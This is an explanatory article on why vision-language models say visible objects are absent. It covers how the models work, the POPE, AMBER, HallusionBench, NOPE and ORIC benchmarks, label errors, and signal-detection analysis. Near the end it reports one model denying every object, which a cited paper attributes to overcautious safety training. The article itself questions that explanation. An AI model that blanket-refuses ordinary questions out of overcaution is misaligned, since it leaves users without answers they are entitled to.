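# Why vision-language models say a visible feature is not there

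## What does it mean for a model to deny something visible?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text as input. Most VLMs in use reply in text, which lets them describe photographs, transcribe labels and answer questions about pictures. Occasionally a VLM answers that something is absent when the image plainly shows it. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a person in a picture is holding a spoon, but the model answers no when asked "Is there a spoon in the image?"

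"False denial" is a convenient name for the error a model makes when it states that something visible is absent, or just answers "no" when asked whether it is there. The model may deny a whole object, part of one, or a finding on a medical scan. The error matters most when the person asking cannot easily check the answer. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed blind and low-vision people who asked such a model about medication and food allergens. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABLE*, a benchmark for visual assistance, note that these users often cannot verify an answer on their own. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but has little reason to when a drafted report lists the finding as absent.

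### How a VLM arrives at an answer

Vo (2026), in the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides the usual design into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The image encoder first cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches. It then lists each patch's pixel values and multiplies that list by a matrix learned in training, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. Further layers let each patch's vector draw on all the others, so the vector for a strip of metal can reflect the hand around it. The final vectors are the image tokens.

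*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 14 × 14, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 image tokens. Doubling each side of the image to 448 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. A spoon that fills a fiftieth of the picture therefore has an area equal to about five patches at the lower resolution and about twenty at the higher one. The language model can learn about the spoon from the picture only through the image tokens.

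A language model also works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own vector. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a language model with a single learned matrix. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies each image vector by this matrix so that the result has the same length as a word vector and can go in the same sequence as the words of the question. Most newer models still start from an encoder that was trained separately, according to Brown and colleagues, but the Chinese company Moonshot trained the encoder of its Kimi K3 from scratch together with the language model. Some models have no encoder and feed the patches more or less directly into the language model.

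The answer itself comes out one token at a time. In symbols:

$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ stands for the image, $x$ for the question, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The formula describes a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the answer, and runs the model again.

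As a made-up example, suppose the model responds to the spoon question by giving "No" a probability of 0.52 and "Yes" 0.46. A program that always picks the most likely token prints "No", and the user sees the same flat denial as if the probability had been 0.99. The "No" then becomes part of the preceding tokens, $y_{<t}$, so the model tends to continue with text that fits it, such as "there is no spoon" or "the person's hand is empty".

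Each word of an answer from LLaVA depends on the image and on all the earlier questions and answers, so the text that influences the model grows as the conversation continues. The image stays in the input throughout, but nothing in the computation requires the model to give it more weight than a sentence the model wrote two turns earlier.

### Models that score captions and write nothing

The term "vision-language model" also covers a quite different type of model, and some papers on negation are only about that type. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each reduces its input to a single vector. The score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between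 their vectors, so it is highest when the vectors point the same way. For each batch of $N$ matching pairs, training raises their $N$ scores and lowers the scores of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations.

The finished model returns only a score for an image and a caption, so it cannot write that a dog is absent. But if it gives "a photo with no dog" a higher score than "a photo of a dog" when the photo has a dog in it, that ranking amounts to a false denial. According to Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, this can happen because CLIP-type models give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector, as if the "no" were not there. They call this tendency to treat a negated phrase like the plain one "affirmation bias".

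Many VLMs that write answers contain part of CLIP, but they don't necessarily share all its faults. LLaVA, for example, uses only CLIP's image encoder, and a separate language model processes the question. If CLIP's image encoder is bad at registering small objects, LLaVA can inherit that weakness. But because LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, only tests on LLaVA itself can show whether it misreads "no dog".

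### Denial, silence and "I cannot tell"

A question whether something is present has four possible outcomes, if the model answers it at all:

| | Model answers that it is present | Model answers that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **The image shows it** | correct yes | false denial |
| **The image does not show it** | fabrication | correct no |

Fabrication is the opposite error to false denial. Si and colleagues illustrate it with a picture that contains a toilet and no sink. The model answers yes when asked whether there is a sink. Anyone trying to reduce one error must also measure the other, since a model that answered "yes" to everything would never deny a visible object but would be useless.

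Free text is harder to classify than answers to questions. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish errors of judgement, where the model gets a question or statement about the image wrong, from errors of description. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual word for text that contradicts the image.) A false denial can occur in either setting. If a model describes the spoon picture and writes "the person's hands are empty", it denies the spoon as firmly as if it had answered "no", even though the phrase contains no "no" or "not". If the description mentions the person and the table but not the spoon, that is an omission. No description lists everything, so leaving an object out makes no claim about it. An omission can still let the user down. Zhao and colleagues include "evidence omission" in their catalogue of failures, with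 the example of a response that leaves out a seating area.

Published terms for this error vary. Si and colleagues classify the spoon case as "omission hallucination", which covers both failing to describe an object and failing to identify it when asked about it. Alhamoud and colleagues use "false negation" for the statement that an image does not include something when it does, which means the same as false denial.

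A labelling scheme in radiology separates these cases. *CheXpert* (2019), a large collection of chest X-rays, comes with labels that a program extracts from radiologists' written reports. The program marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, and leaves it blank if the report never mentions it. Radiologists often leave negative findings out of their reports, according to *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating such reports, so anyone who treated every blank as negative would count denials that nobody had made.

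The "uncertain" label corresponds to a model's "I cannot tell", which is the right answer when the picture does not settle the question. The instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tell a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, if something blocks the view of the critical evidence, or if that evidence is too small, blurred, outside the frame or absent altogether. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) likewise treats a question as unanswerable when the visual evidence it requires is absent or insufficient. Applying this rule takes some care when the question is whether something is present. If a clear picture has no dog in it, "What colour is the dog's collar?" is unanswerable, but the answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" is no. "Is there a dog in the room?" may still be unanswerable, because the dog could be behind the camera.

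A hedged denial is still a denial. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics questions about videos, counts a reply that expresses doubt and then commits to an answer as an answer. By the same rule, "I'm not certain, but there doesn't seem to be a spoon" is a false denial when the spoon is visible. "I can't tell from this picture" is an abstention, though an unnecessary one if anyone else could tell. It doesn't help the user, but it doesn't give them a false belief about the spoon either.

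### One dog, four prompts

Someone might show a VLM that answers in text a well-lit photograph of a dog on a rug, with the dog in the middle of the frame.

If a model answers no to "Is there a dog?" when the image shows one, the natural explanation is that it missed the dog, since the question contains no negation to misread and there is no earlier conversation to follow. "Missed" could mean that the image tokens carry too little information about the dog, or that they carry enough and the language model still gives "No" the higher probability. Si and colleagues offer the spoon case as evidence for the second possibility.

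If the question is instead "Is the dog missing?", the right answer is no, and answering yes denies that the dog is there. A model that fails to detect the dog will answer yes. A model that detects the dog may also answer yes if it treats the question as "Is the dog there?". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of misreading with questions such as "Who did not write this book?", which a model may answer as though the "not" were absent. A model that both fails to detect the dog and ignores the word "missing" will answer no and be right by accident. One-word answers don't show which of these mistakes a model has made, whereas "Yes, there is a dog on the rug" would at least show that it detected the dog but misread the question.

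The third prompt asks which of two descriptions fits the picture, "dog" or "no dog". A model that missed the dog picks "no dog". If the model detected the dog but treats "no dog" as another mention of a dog, both options seem to fit, and something irrelevant, such as their order, may decide between them. Similarly, a CLIP-type model would give the two descriptions close scores, say 0.30 and 0.31 (invented again), and either could score higher. Alhamoud and colleagues built a medical version of this choice, in which one option states that a chest X-ray shows lung opacity, an area that looks whiter than it should, and the other states that it does not.

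For the fourth prompt, suppose the model has already answered "There is no dog", and the user asks, "Are you sure there is no dog?" The model repeats, "There is no dog". The repeated answer could have any of three causes. The model may have missed the dog both times. It may have misinterpreted the "no" in the user's question and answered a different question. Or its earlier answer, which is now part of its input, may have made the repetition likely, even though the model would have said yes to a plain question about the same photograph in a new conversation.

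The reply reads the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself show which one occurred. Changing one thing at a time can help. If the denial disappears when the user asks the same question in a new conversation, the earlier text is the most likely cause. If it disappears only when the user removes "no" from the question, the wording is the most likely cause. If the model still answers no to "Is there a dog?" with nothing before it, it has most likely missed the dog. Even when the earlier text is the cause, the first denial in the conversation needs its own explanation, because there was no earlier denial to repeat. The model may have missed the dog or misread the question, or the first denial may have come from the user, perhaps in an opening question such as "There's no dog in this one, is there?".

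## How are false denials measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is the standard test of whether a VLM can tell which objects are in a picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed it to catch fabrications. But half of its questions are about objects that are in the picture, so it can also be used to count false denials.

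### How POPE works

Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which human annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, such as people, chairs and broccoli. They wrote six questions for each photograph, 3,000 in total, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". For each photograph, three questions were about objects the annotators had marked, so the right answer was yes, and three were about objects they had not marked, so the right answer was no.

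POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose absent objects. The random version draws them at random from the kinds of object that the photograph lacks. The popular version uses the absent kinds that are most common in the whole collection. For the adversarial version, Li and colleagues chose the absent kinds that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) gives the example of a snowboarding scene with a question about skis. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together will tend to say yes.

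The adversarial version is harder only on questions about absent objects, which test for fabrication. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*, a re-examination of the test, that all three versions share the same 1,500 questions about present objects. InstructBLIP, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.73% of the questions in the random version correctly but only 74.37% in the adversarial version. Its recall on present objects barely changed, from 93.93% to 93.33%.

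### One accuracy, two kinds of error

Every POPE answer is a correct yes (TP, for "true positive"), a false denial (FN, "false negative"), a fabrication (FP) or a correct no (TN). The usual scores combine these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN} \qquad \text{yes ratio} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

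Recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers yes, so one minus recall is the false-denial rate. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main score. It combines precision and recall into $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (An, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA, that make a good worked example, though they are too old to show how current models perform. On the random version, the 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 83.29%, a precision of 92.13% and a recall of 72.80%. A recall of 72.80% on 1,500 present objects means 1,092 correct yes answers and 408 false denials. Those 1,092 correct answers were 92.13% of all the model's yes answers, so it said yes about 1,185 times, and about 93 of these were fabrications.

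So LLaVA-1.5 made more than four false denials for every fabrication, but its accuracy of 83% doesn't show this imbalance. A hypothetical model with 93 false denials and 408 fabrications would have the same accuracy. F1 doesn't solve the problem, because it favours models that say yes. The hypothetical model would get an F1 of 84.9%, against 81.3% for LLaVA-1.5. A model that said yes to everything would get 66.7%, and one that said no to everything would get zero.

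Many papers report only accuracy, F1 and the yes ratio, but on a balanced test readers can calculate recall by adding accuracy to the yes ratio and subtracting one half. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports results for nine models on 200 questions from each version of POPE, and describes the benchmark as saturated because seven of the nine exceed 85%. On the random version, one of them, Phi-3.5-Vision, had 87.0% accuracy and a yes ratio of 39.0%. Its recall was therefore 76%, with 24 apparent false denials among 100 present objects and only 2 fabrications among 100 absent ones. There is little room left to reduce fabrications on that version, but there seems to be plenty of room to reduce denials.

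The imbalance was reversed when POPE was new. In Li and colleagues' tests, the original LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions in the random version and falsely denied only about 3 of the 1,500 objects that were present. Researchers at the time understandably worried mainly about fabrication.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A model could make many false denials because it is bad at telling present objects from absent ones, or because it needs a lot of evidence before it says yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human perception, separates these two possibilities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer that has some amount of evidence for each question and says yes when that amount exceeds a threshold. Present objects produce more evidence on average than absent ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold leads to some errors.

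Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the recall, $H$, and the fabrication rate, $F$, which is the share of absent objects to which the model says yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -0.5\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

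The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For LLaVA-1.5, $H$ is 0.728 and $F$ is about 93 out of 1,500, or 0.0622. Therefore $z(H) = 0.607$ and $z(F) = -1.537$, which makes $d'$ about 2.14 and $c$ about 0.46.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies the same formulas to VLMs that judge whether two photographs show the same animal, and classes a $d'$ of 2.0 as strong. A positive $c$ means that the model requires more evidence to answer yes than a neutral observer would, which leads to fewer fabrications but more false denials. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) describes the same tradeoff in people who adopt a stricter criterion.

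The formulas can also be used to estimate roughly how many false denials come from the strict criterion. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, LLaVA-1.5 would make about 213 false denials and 213 fabrications. By this estimate, a neutral criterion would remove nearly half of its 408 false denials but add about 120 fabrications. The calculation assumes that both distributions are bell curves with equal spread, which cannot be tested with a single pair of $H$ and $F$. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions.

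The distinction matters when evaluating any method meant to reduce false denials. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a VLM assesses damage to buildings, points out that a looser criterion can raise recall, accuracy and F1 even if the model becomes no better at telling the cases apart. Higher recall is evidence of better perception only if $d'$ also rises. But $d'$ summarises the whole path from picture to answer, so a low value does not show which part of the model is at fault.

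### When the answer key is wrong

All the figures so far assume that COCO's annotators were right. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the 500 photographs, and two people agreed on a new label for each question. Of POPE's "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The "no" labels were much more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous across POPE's three versions.

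These labelling mistakes count against models that say no. If a model correctly answers that there is no broccoli on the plate, POPE scores the answer as a false denial. About 140 of the 1,500 labels (9.3%) are wrong, so up to 140 of LLaVA-1.5's 408 apparent denials, or about a third, could have been correct. Another 207 or so questions had ambiguous labels. If the model said no to all of those too, only about 60 clear false denials remain. If it instead said yes to every question with a wrong or ambiguous label, all 408 denials were false. The published totals therefore allow a false-denial rate anywhere from 5% to 35% of the roughly 1,150 objects that are clearly visible.

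Neither extreme is likely. Neuhaus and Hein did not test LLaVA-1.5, but they rescored 17 newer models after correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous questions. On the random version, Ovis2-4B's apparent false denials fell from 206 to 46. PaliGemma-3B, which had the most, went from 340 to about 157 on average over the three versions. If LLaVA-1.5 resembled PaliGemma-3B, perhaps 190 of its 408 apparent denials, a bit under half, would remain. This is only a guess, but it would still mean that the model denied about one clearly visible object in six. Phi-3.5-Vision's 24 apparent denials should be treated with the same caution, since about 23 in every 100 "yes" labels are wrong or ambiguous.

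The corrections also changed which models looked best. By F1 averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while its larger sibling InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Ovis2-4B took the lead. Rankings by recall alone or precision alone stayed roughly the same. The counts for the two InternVL models on the random version help explain the change (the last two columns apply the formulas above to Neuhaus and Hein's counts):

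| Model | Labels | False denials | Fabrications | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | original | 98 of 1,500 | 60 of 1,500 | 3.26 | 0.12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | original | 254 of 1,500 | 12 of 1,500 | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | corrected | 9 of 1,159 | 111 of 1,615 | 3.90 | −0.47 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | corrected | 69 of 1,159 | 33 of 1,615 | 3.60 | 0.24 |

The smaller model answers yes more readily, and the original labels counted some of its yes answers about absent objects as correct. It seemed slightly biased towards no on those labels, but on the corrected labels it is clearly biased towards yes and has the higher sensitivity of the two models. So even the sign of $c$ can depend on which labels are used.

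Labels generated by a program raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues built a second POPE on COCO photographs using SEEM, an automatic tool that divides an image into objects, instead of the human annotations. On the random version, MiniGPT-4's false-denial rate rose from 17% to 36%. They attribute the lower scores on the SEEM-based test to SEEM's finer division of the image. A test that includes every small item in a scene will produce more denials than one limited to the objects annotators chose to mark.

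COCO's labels are also incomplete. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 600 COCO images and found that 13.1% of the visible objects had no label. Some answers counted as fabrications must therefore be correct. The effect on POPE is smaller than one might expect from that figure, since one unlabelled person in a labelled crowd doesn't change the answer to "Is there a person in the image?".

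### Turning a reply into a yes or a no

Even with a perfect answer key, a researcher has to decide what the model answered. One method compares the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token. Jayakumar and Thilak found that this method can give badly wrong results, because LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several tokens for each word, with or without a capital letter and a preceding space. In 9,000 questions, the model's top choice was always the capitalised form with a preceding space. An evaluation program that compares the lower-case forms without a space therefore uses the scores of two tokens that the model never chose.

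The choice of tokens greatly changed the number of apparent false denials. On the random version, the right tokens gave a recall of 79.40%, or 309 false denials, while the wrong tokens gave 96.07%, or 59 false denials, for the same answers. When Jayakumar and Thilak used LLaVA-1.5's token numbers on two models with different vocabularies, F1 fell to zero, so every present object counted as denied. They also surveyed six papers that report POPE results for LLaVA-1.5, and none described its method for reading off the answers. The baseline F1 scores in those papers for the adversarial version ranged from 73.54% to 82.07%, though other differences in set-up may account for some or all of that spread.

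Their 309 also differs from the 408 in the worked example, although both figures come from the same version of the same model. An and colleagues drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, whereas Jayakumar and Thilak always took the most likely token and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. Comparing false-denial rates from two papers requires checking such details.

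The other common method is to search the reply for the words "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues note that some replies contain neither word. A simple search would miss "The person is holding a spoon", for example, even though it means yes. In Jayakumar and Thilak's audit, the search picked up the wrong part of InstructBLIP's text and counted every answer as yes, which would reduce its false-denial rate to zero. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), who built the *HallusionBench* test, instead had GPT-4 judge the replies, including those from GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images). GPT-4 judged 65.28% of GPT-4V's answers correct, and human judges put the figure at 67.58%. The two figures are close enough for comparing very different models, but a two-point error would matter for a false-denial rate of 5%.

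Li and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question affects POPE scores. They tried four phrasings, such as "Can you see a chair in the image?", and concluded that POPE was stable because F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65%. But they tested only the original LLaVA, which says "yes" to almost everything and so gets an F1 near 66.7% whatever the wording. Their result therefore doesn't show that wording has no effect on the false-denial rate of a model that says "no" more often. Wording does vary in practice. For example, the POPE prompt in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) ends with "Please answer yes or no", which is not in the original template. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) made a bigger change by moving the question from the text into the image. LLaVA-1.5 then said "yes" 99% of the time, so very few of its answers could be false denials, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 55%.

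A model that has to choose between yes and no may say no when it cannot tell. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) allowed a third answer, "Unknown", on POPE. This made little difference to the overall pattern of results, though some models used the option more than others when the image was badly degraded. The wording of such an option also matters. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a small Qwen model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions about images in thick fog, but abstained on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". Another small model chose the longer option for 96% of clear images. On one set of unanswerable questions in *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time when given a list of answers and 89% without one. A false-denial rate from a test with an "unsure" option is therefore of little use unless it is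 reported with the abstention rate on visible objects.

**Captions.** *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has models describe a picture and calculates Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 51.0% and GPT-4V 67.1%. The models left out the remaining objects but did not deny that they were there. The program extracts nouns from the description and compares them with the list of visible objects, so a denial such as "there is no spoon" would apparently count as a mention of the spoon and raise the score.

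Li and colleagues used captions to check POPE. InstructBLIP had answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. They took this as a sign that the no answers reflected what the model perceived. The evidence is weak, because InstructBLIP's captions in the same paper averaged about eight words, and a caption that short leaves out most objects whether or not the model perceived them.

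### What other tests can show

AMBER also has yes/no questions, but the correct answer to all 4,924 of its questions about whether an object exists is no. Wang and colleagues compute recall over the questions whose correct answer is no, so GPT-4V's 89.6% recall for existence is the share of these questions on which it correctly said the object was absent. Only AMBER's questions about attributes and about contact between objects can catch a false denial, such as a model saying that a visibly open door is not open.

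HallusionBench consists of 1,129 questions about material such as optical illusions, charts, maps and short image sequences. Many come in pairs where an edit to the image reverses the right answer. Guan and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered yes 27 percentage points more often than was correct. On POPE's random version, figures from An and colleagues imply that a model of the same name and size answered yes about 10 points too rarely. A model's lean towards yes or no can therefore change with the test, and a lean measured on everyday photographs may not carry over to charts or X-rays.

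The fourth instrument is NOPE, introduced in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2024). It consists of about 29,500 generated questions whose right answer is a word like "none" or "nobody". All ten models tested scored below 10%, which indicates a high rate of fabrication. NOPE can't measure false denial, because a model that answered "none" to every question would get a perfect score.

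| Test | What it can show about false denial | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | How often a model says no to a marked object, if the paper reports recall or the yes ratio | Whether the label was right, or why the model said no |
| AMBER | Denial of a visible attribute or contact; omissions in captions | Denial of whole objects |
| HallusionBench | Whether a model leans towards yes or no, and whether an edited image changes its answer | A false-denial rate for ordinary objects; unclear replies also count as errors when there is an image |
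| NOPE | Nothing, because it concerns only absent objects | Any false denial |

POPE is the only one of the four that gives a false-denial rate for whole objects, and it covers only 80 common kinds of object and plainly worded questions. Other researchers have since built ORIC-Bench for objects in unlikely settings, NegBench for negated wording, and CXR-ContraBench for chest X-rays.

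## How often do models miss or deny what is in plain view?

How often a model denies something visible depends heavily on whether the thing is where one would expect it. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on 3 and 4 October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each photograph showed an everyday object, and the model had to judge whether one part of it, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On 452 questions about parts in plain view, the number of wrong "not visible" answers ranged from 1 (0.2%) for GPT-6.1 Sol to 26 (5.8%) for Grok 4.7. Bad labels inflate the false-denial rate on POPE but can hardly matter here, because three people answered the same questions about the same photographs and all of them found every part visible.

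These low rates are weaker evidence of good perception than they seem. Luo and colleagues also erased the part from a copy of each photograph, and the models claimed to see it in 30% to 60% of the copies. GPT-6.1 Sol made 1 denial and about 240 fabrications, which corresponds to a criterion of about −1.5, a strong bias toward saying the part is there. A model with that bias could get most of the unedited photographs right just by assuming that bicycles have handlebars.

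Omissions were more common than denials. When Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, the models left out 10% to 14% of the visible parts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 denied 1.5% of the visible parts when asked about them, but left 11% out of its lists. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) also found that models given another task leave out safety-critical things that they do report when asked openly.

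Denials are much more frequent in some practical settings. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (November 2026), a paper on robot navigation, a VLM checked camera images for one of four targets: a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone or a person. People could see the target in 63 of the 256 images. The VLM missed it in 21 of those (33%) and never reported a target that wasn't there. It found the cone every time but missed the blue chair in two thirds of the images that showed it. It missed 28.6% of targets even when they were in clear view, and 42.9% when they were partly hidden.

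When the query named a broader category, the VLM found 11 of the 21 missed targets. So perhaps half of these errors came from failing to match the object to an exact description. The model may have detected a chair but not identified it as a "blue office chair". But a broader description is easier to satisfy, so the change would only be an improvement if it didn't also lead to false reports.

### Objects that do not fit the scene

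*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests models on objects that are unlikely in the surrounding scene. In one example, a picture of an office with a train in it, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but said there was no train.

ORIC-Bench uses COCO photographs and their labels, as POPE does, but chooses the objects differently. To find a present object that doesn't fit the scene, Li, Ling and colleagues sort the labelled objects in a photograph by the area they cover. They treat the larger half as background and the smaller half as candidates for a question. They then give GPT-5 only the names of the background objects, without the photograph, and have it predict whether a candidate is also present. They draw the objects to ask about at random from the candidates that GPT-5 predicts are absent.

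For absent objects, the aim is instead to find things one would expect in the scene. CLIP first finds another photograph that looks most like the original. It then scores that second photograph against captions such as "an image contains an oven", one for each kind of object missing from the original. The absent objects with the highest scores become the subjects of the questions.

The result is 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. Li, Ling and colleagues asked 18 VLMs each question in four phrasings, such as "Does the image contain a train?" and "Have you noticed a train in the image?", and averaged the results. The newest models were the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the figures are more than a model generation old. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

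| Model | Recall on present objects | Fabrication rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 81.50% | 32.4% | 1.35 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.55% | 15.3% | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 70.88% | 13.4% | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 38.25% | 8.4% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0 | not defined |

GPT-5's fabrication rate is probably about 13.4%. Li, Ling and colleagues report a recall of 88.62% on absent objects, which would make the rate 11.4%, but that recall is probably a typo because GPT-5's yes ratio and overall recall in the same row both imply about 13.4%. Using 11.4% would give GPT-5 a sensitivity of 1.76 and a criterion of 0.33, and would barely change the comparison with the other models.

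GPT-5 was better than LLaVA-v1.6 at telling present objects from absent ones, but it denied more of the present objects (29% versus 18.5%) because its criterion for saying an object was present was stricter. With the same sensitivity but LLaVA-v1.6's criterion, GPT-5 would have found about 85% of the present objects and fabricated about 27% of the absent ones, both better than LLaVA-v1.6's rates. GLM-4v-9B had a very strict criterion and low sensitivity, so loosening the criterion alone would have reduced its denials but added many fabrications.

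Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this to an "overfitted identity-safety heuristic", apparently meaning that safety training about identifying people led the model to deny objects in general. Neither they nor the supplement to *ORIC* gives evidence for this. The supplement shows that Llama also answered no to every POPE question, but then contradicts its own table by listing Llama among the models with a high proportion of "yes" answers.

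The zeros could have a more mundane cause, such as a mix-up over which model was tested or a program that misread its replies. The paper cited for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is about Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety filter rather than a general assistant, though this may only be a citation error. Without the raw replies, the 0.00% is not evidence of how well Llama recognises objects.

### Small objects and unlikely objects

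An object's size and the scene it appears in both predict whether models deny it is there. Li, Ling and colleagues compared recall on 1,000 questions about present objects from each test, and grouped the objects as small (under 24 × 24 pixels in area), medium, or large (96 × 96 or more). If the photograph is not resized, an object at the upper limit of "small" covers about the area of three of the 14 × 14-pixel patches that many encoders use.

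| Model and test | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, POPE | 78.24% | 88.48% | 94.30% |
| GPT-5, ORIC-Bench | 67.85% | 71.69% | 84.34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 79.96% | 89.71% | 96.40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ORIC-Bench | 69.96% | 77.67% | 85.24% |

ORIC-Bench's questions only concern the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so it has more small objects than POPE (45% against 28%) and far fewer large ones (14% against 37%). Some of the extra denials must therefore be due to size. As a rough estimate, weighting the figures in the table by POPE's mix of sizes gives GPT-5 a recall of about 88% on POPE. Weighting them by ORIC-Bench's mix lowers this to about 85%, but GPT-5's recall on ORIC-Bench itself was about 72%. Size thus explains about 3 of the 16 points, and the other 13 are a difference in recall between objects of roughly the same size.

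Li, Ling and colleagues explain the remaining gap as a conflict between evidence from the region of the image that contains the object and evidence from the scene around it. When the region is unclear, the scene determines the answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pixels in one region are four times as likely if a train is there as if it isn't. In a railway yard, where half of all pictures include a train, the odds of a train become 4 to 1, and the right answer is yes. In an office, where one picture in a hundred includes a train, the odds are 4 to 99. The probability of a train is then about 4%, so the same pixels lead the model to answer no.

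By this reasoning, some of the denials on ORIC-Bench are sensible guesses. An ideal observer with the same unclear evidence would also say no and would be right about most offices, but ORIC-Bench contains only the exceptions. A denial is less reasonable when the object is large enough to be clear and the model still relies on the scene, which seems to happen. GPT-5 denied about 16% of the large objects on ORIC-Bench, compared with 6% on POPE.

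The best direct evidence for the scene explanation is a comparison in the supplement between objects drawn at random and objects selected by GPT-5. GPT-5's recall on present objects was 81.53% with the random objects and 71.92% with the selected ones. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 82.95% to 74.28%, and Emu3, an older model without an image encoder, fell from 67.25% to 48.75%. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that looks for named objects in an image and doesn't converse, lost only about 4 points and still found 91.60%, but it also reported 45% of the absent objects in the full test. The random objects may have been larger on average than the selected ones, so the scene may not account for all of the difference. GPT-5's drop was not unusually large, although an obvious worry about the design was that the questions it had helped to choose would be especially hard for it.

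Questions that involve a mismatch between an object and the scene as a whole seem to be common in ORIC-Bench but not especially hard. Li, Ling and colleagues examined questions that the top three models got wrong in all four phrasings. Scene-level mismatches were the most common type, at 47% of the errors they classified, and they conclude that scenes pose the greatest difficulty. But these mismatches also made up nearly half of the ORIC questions in a sample they checked by hand.

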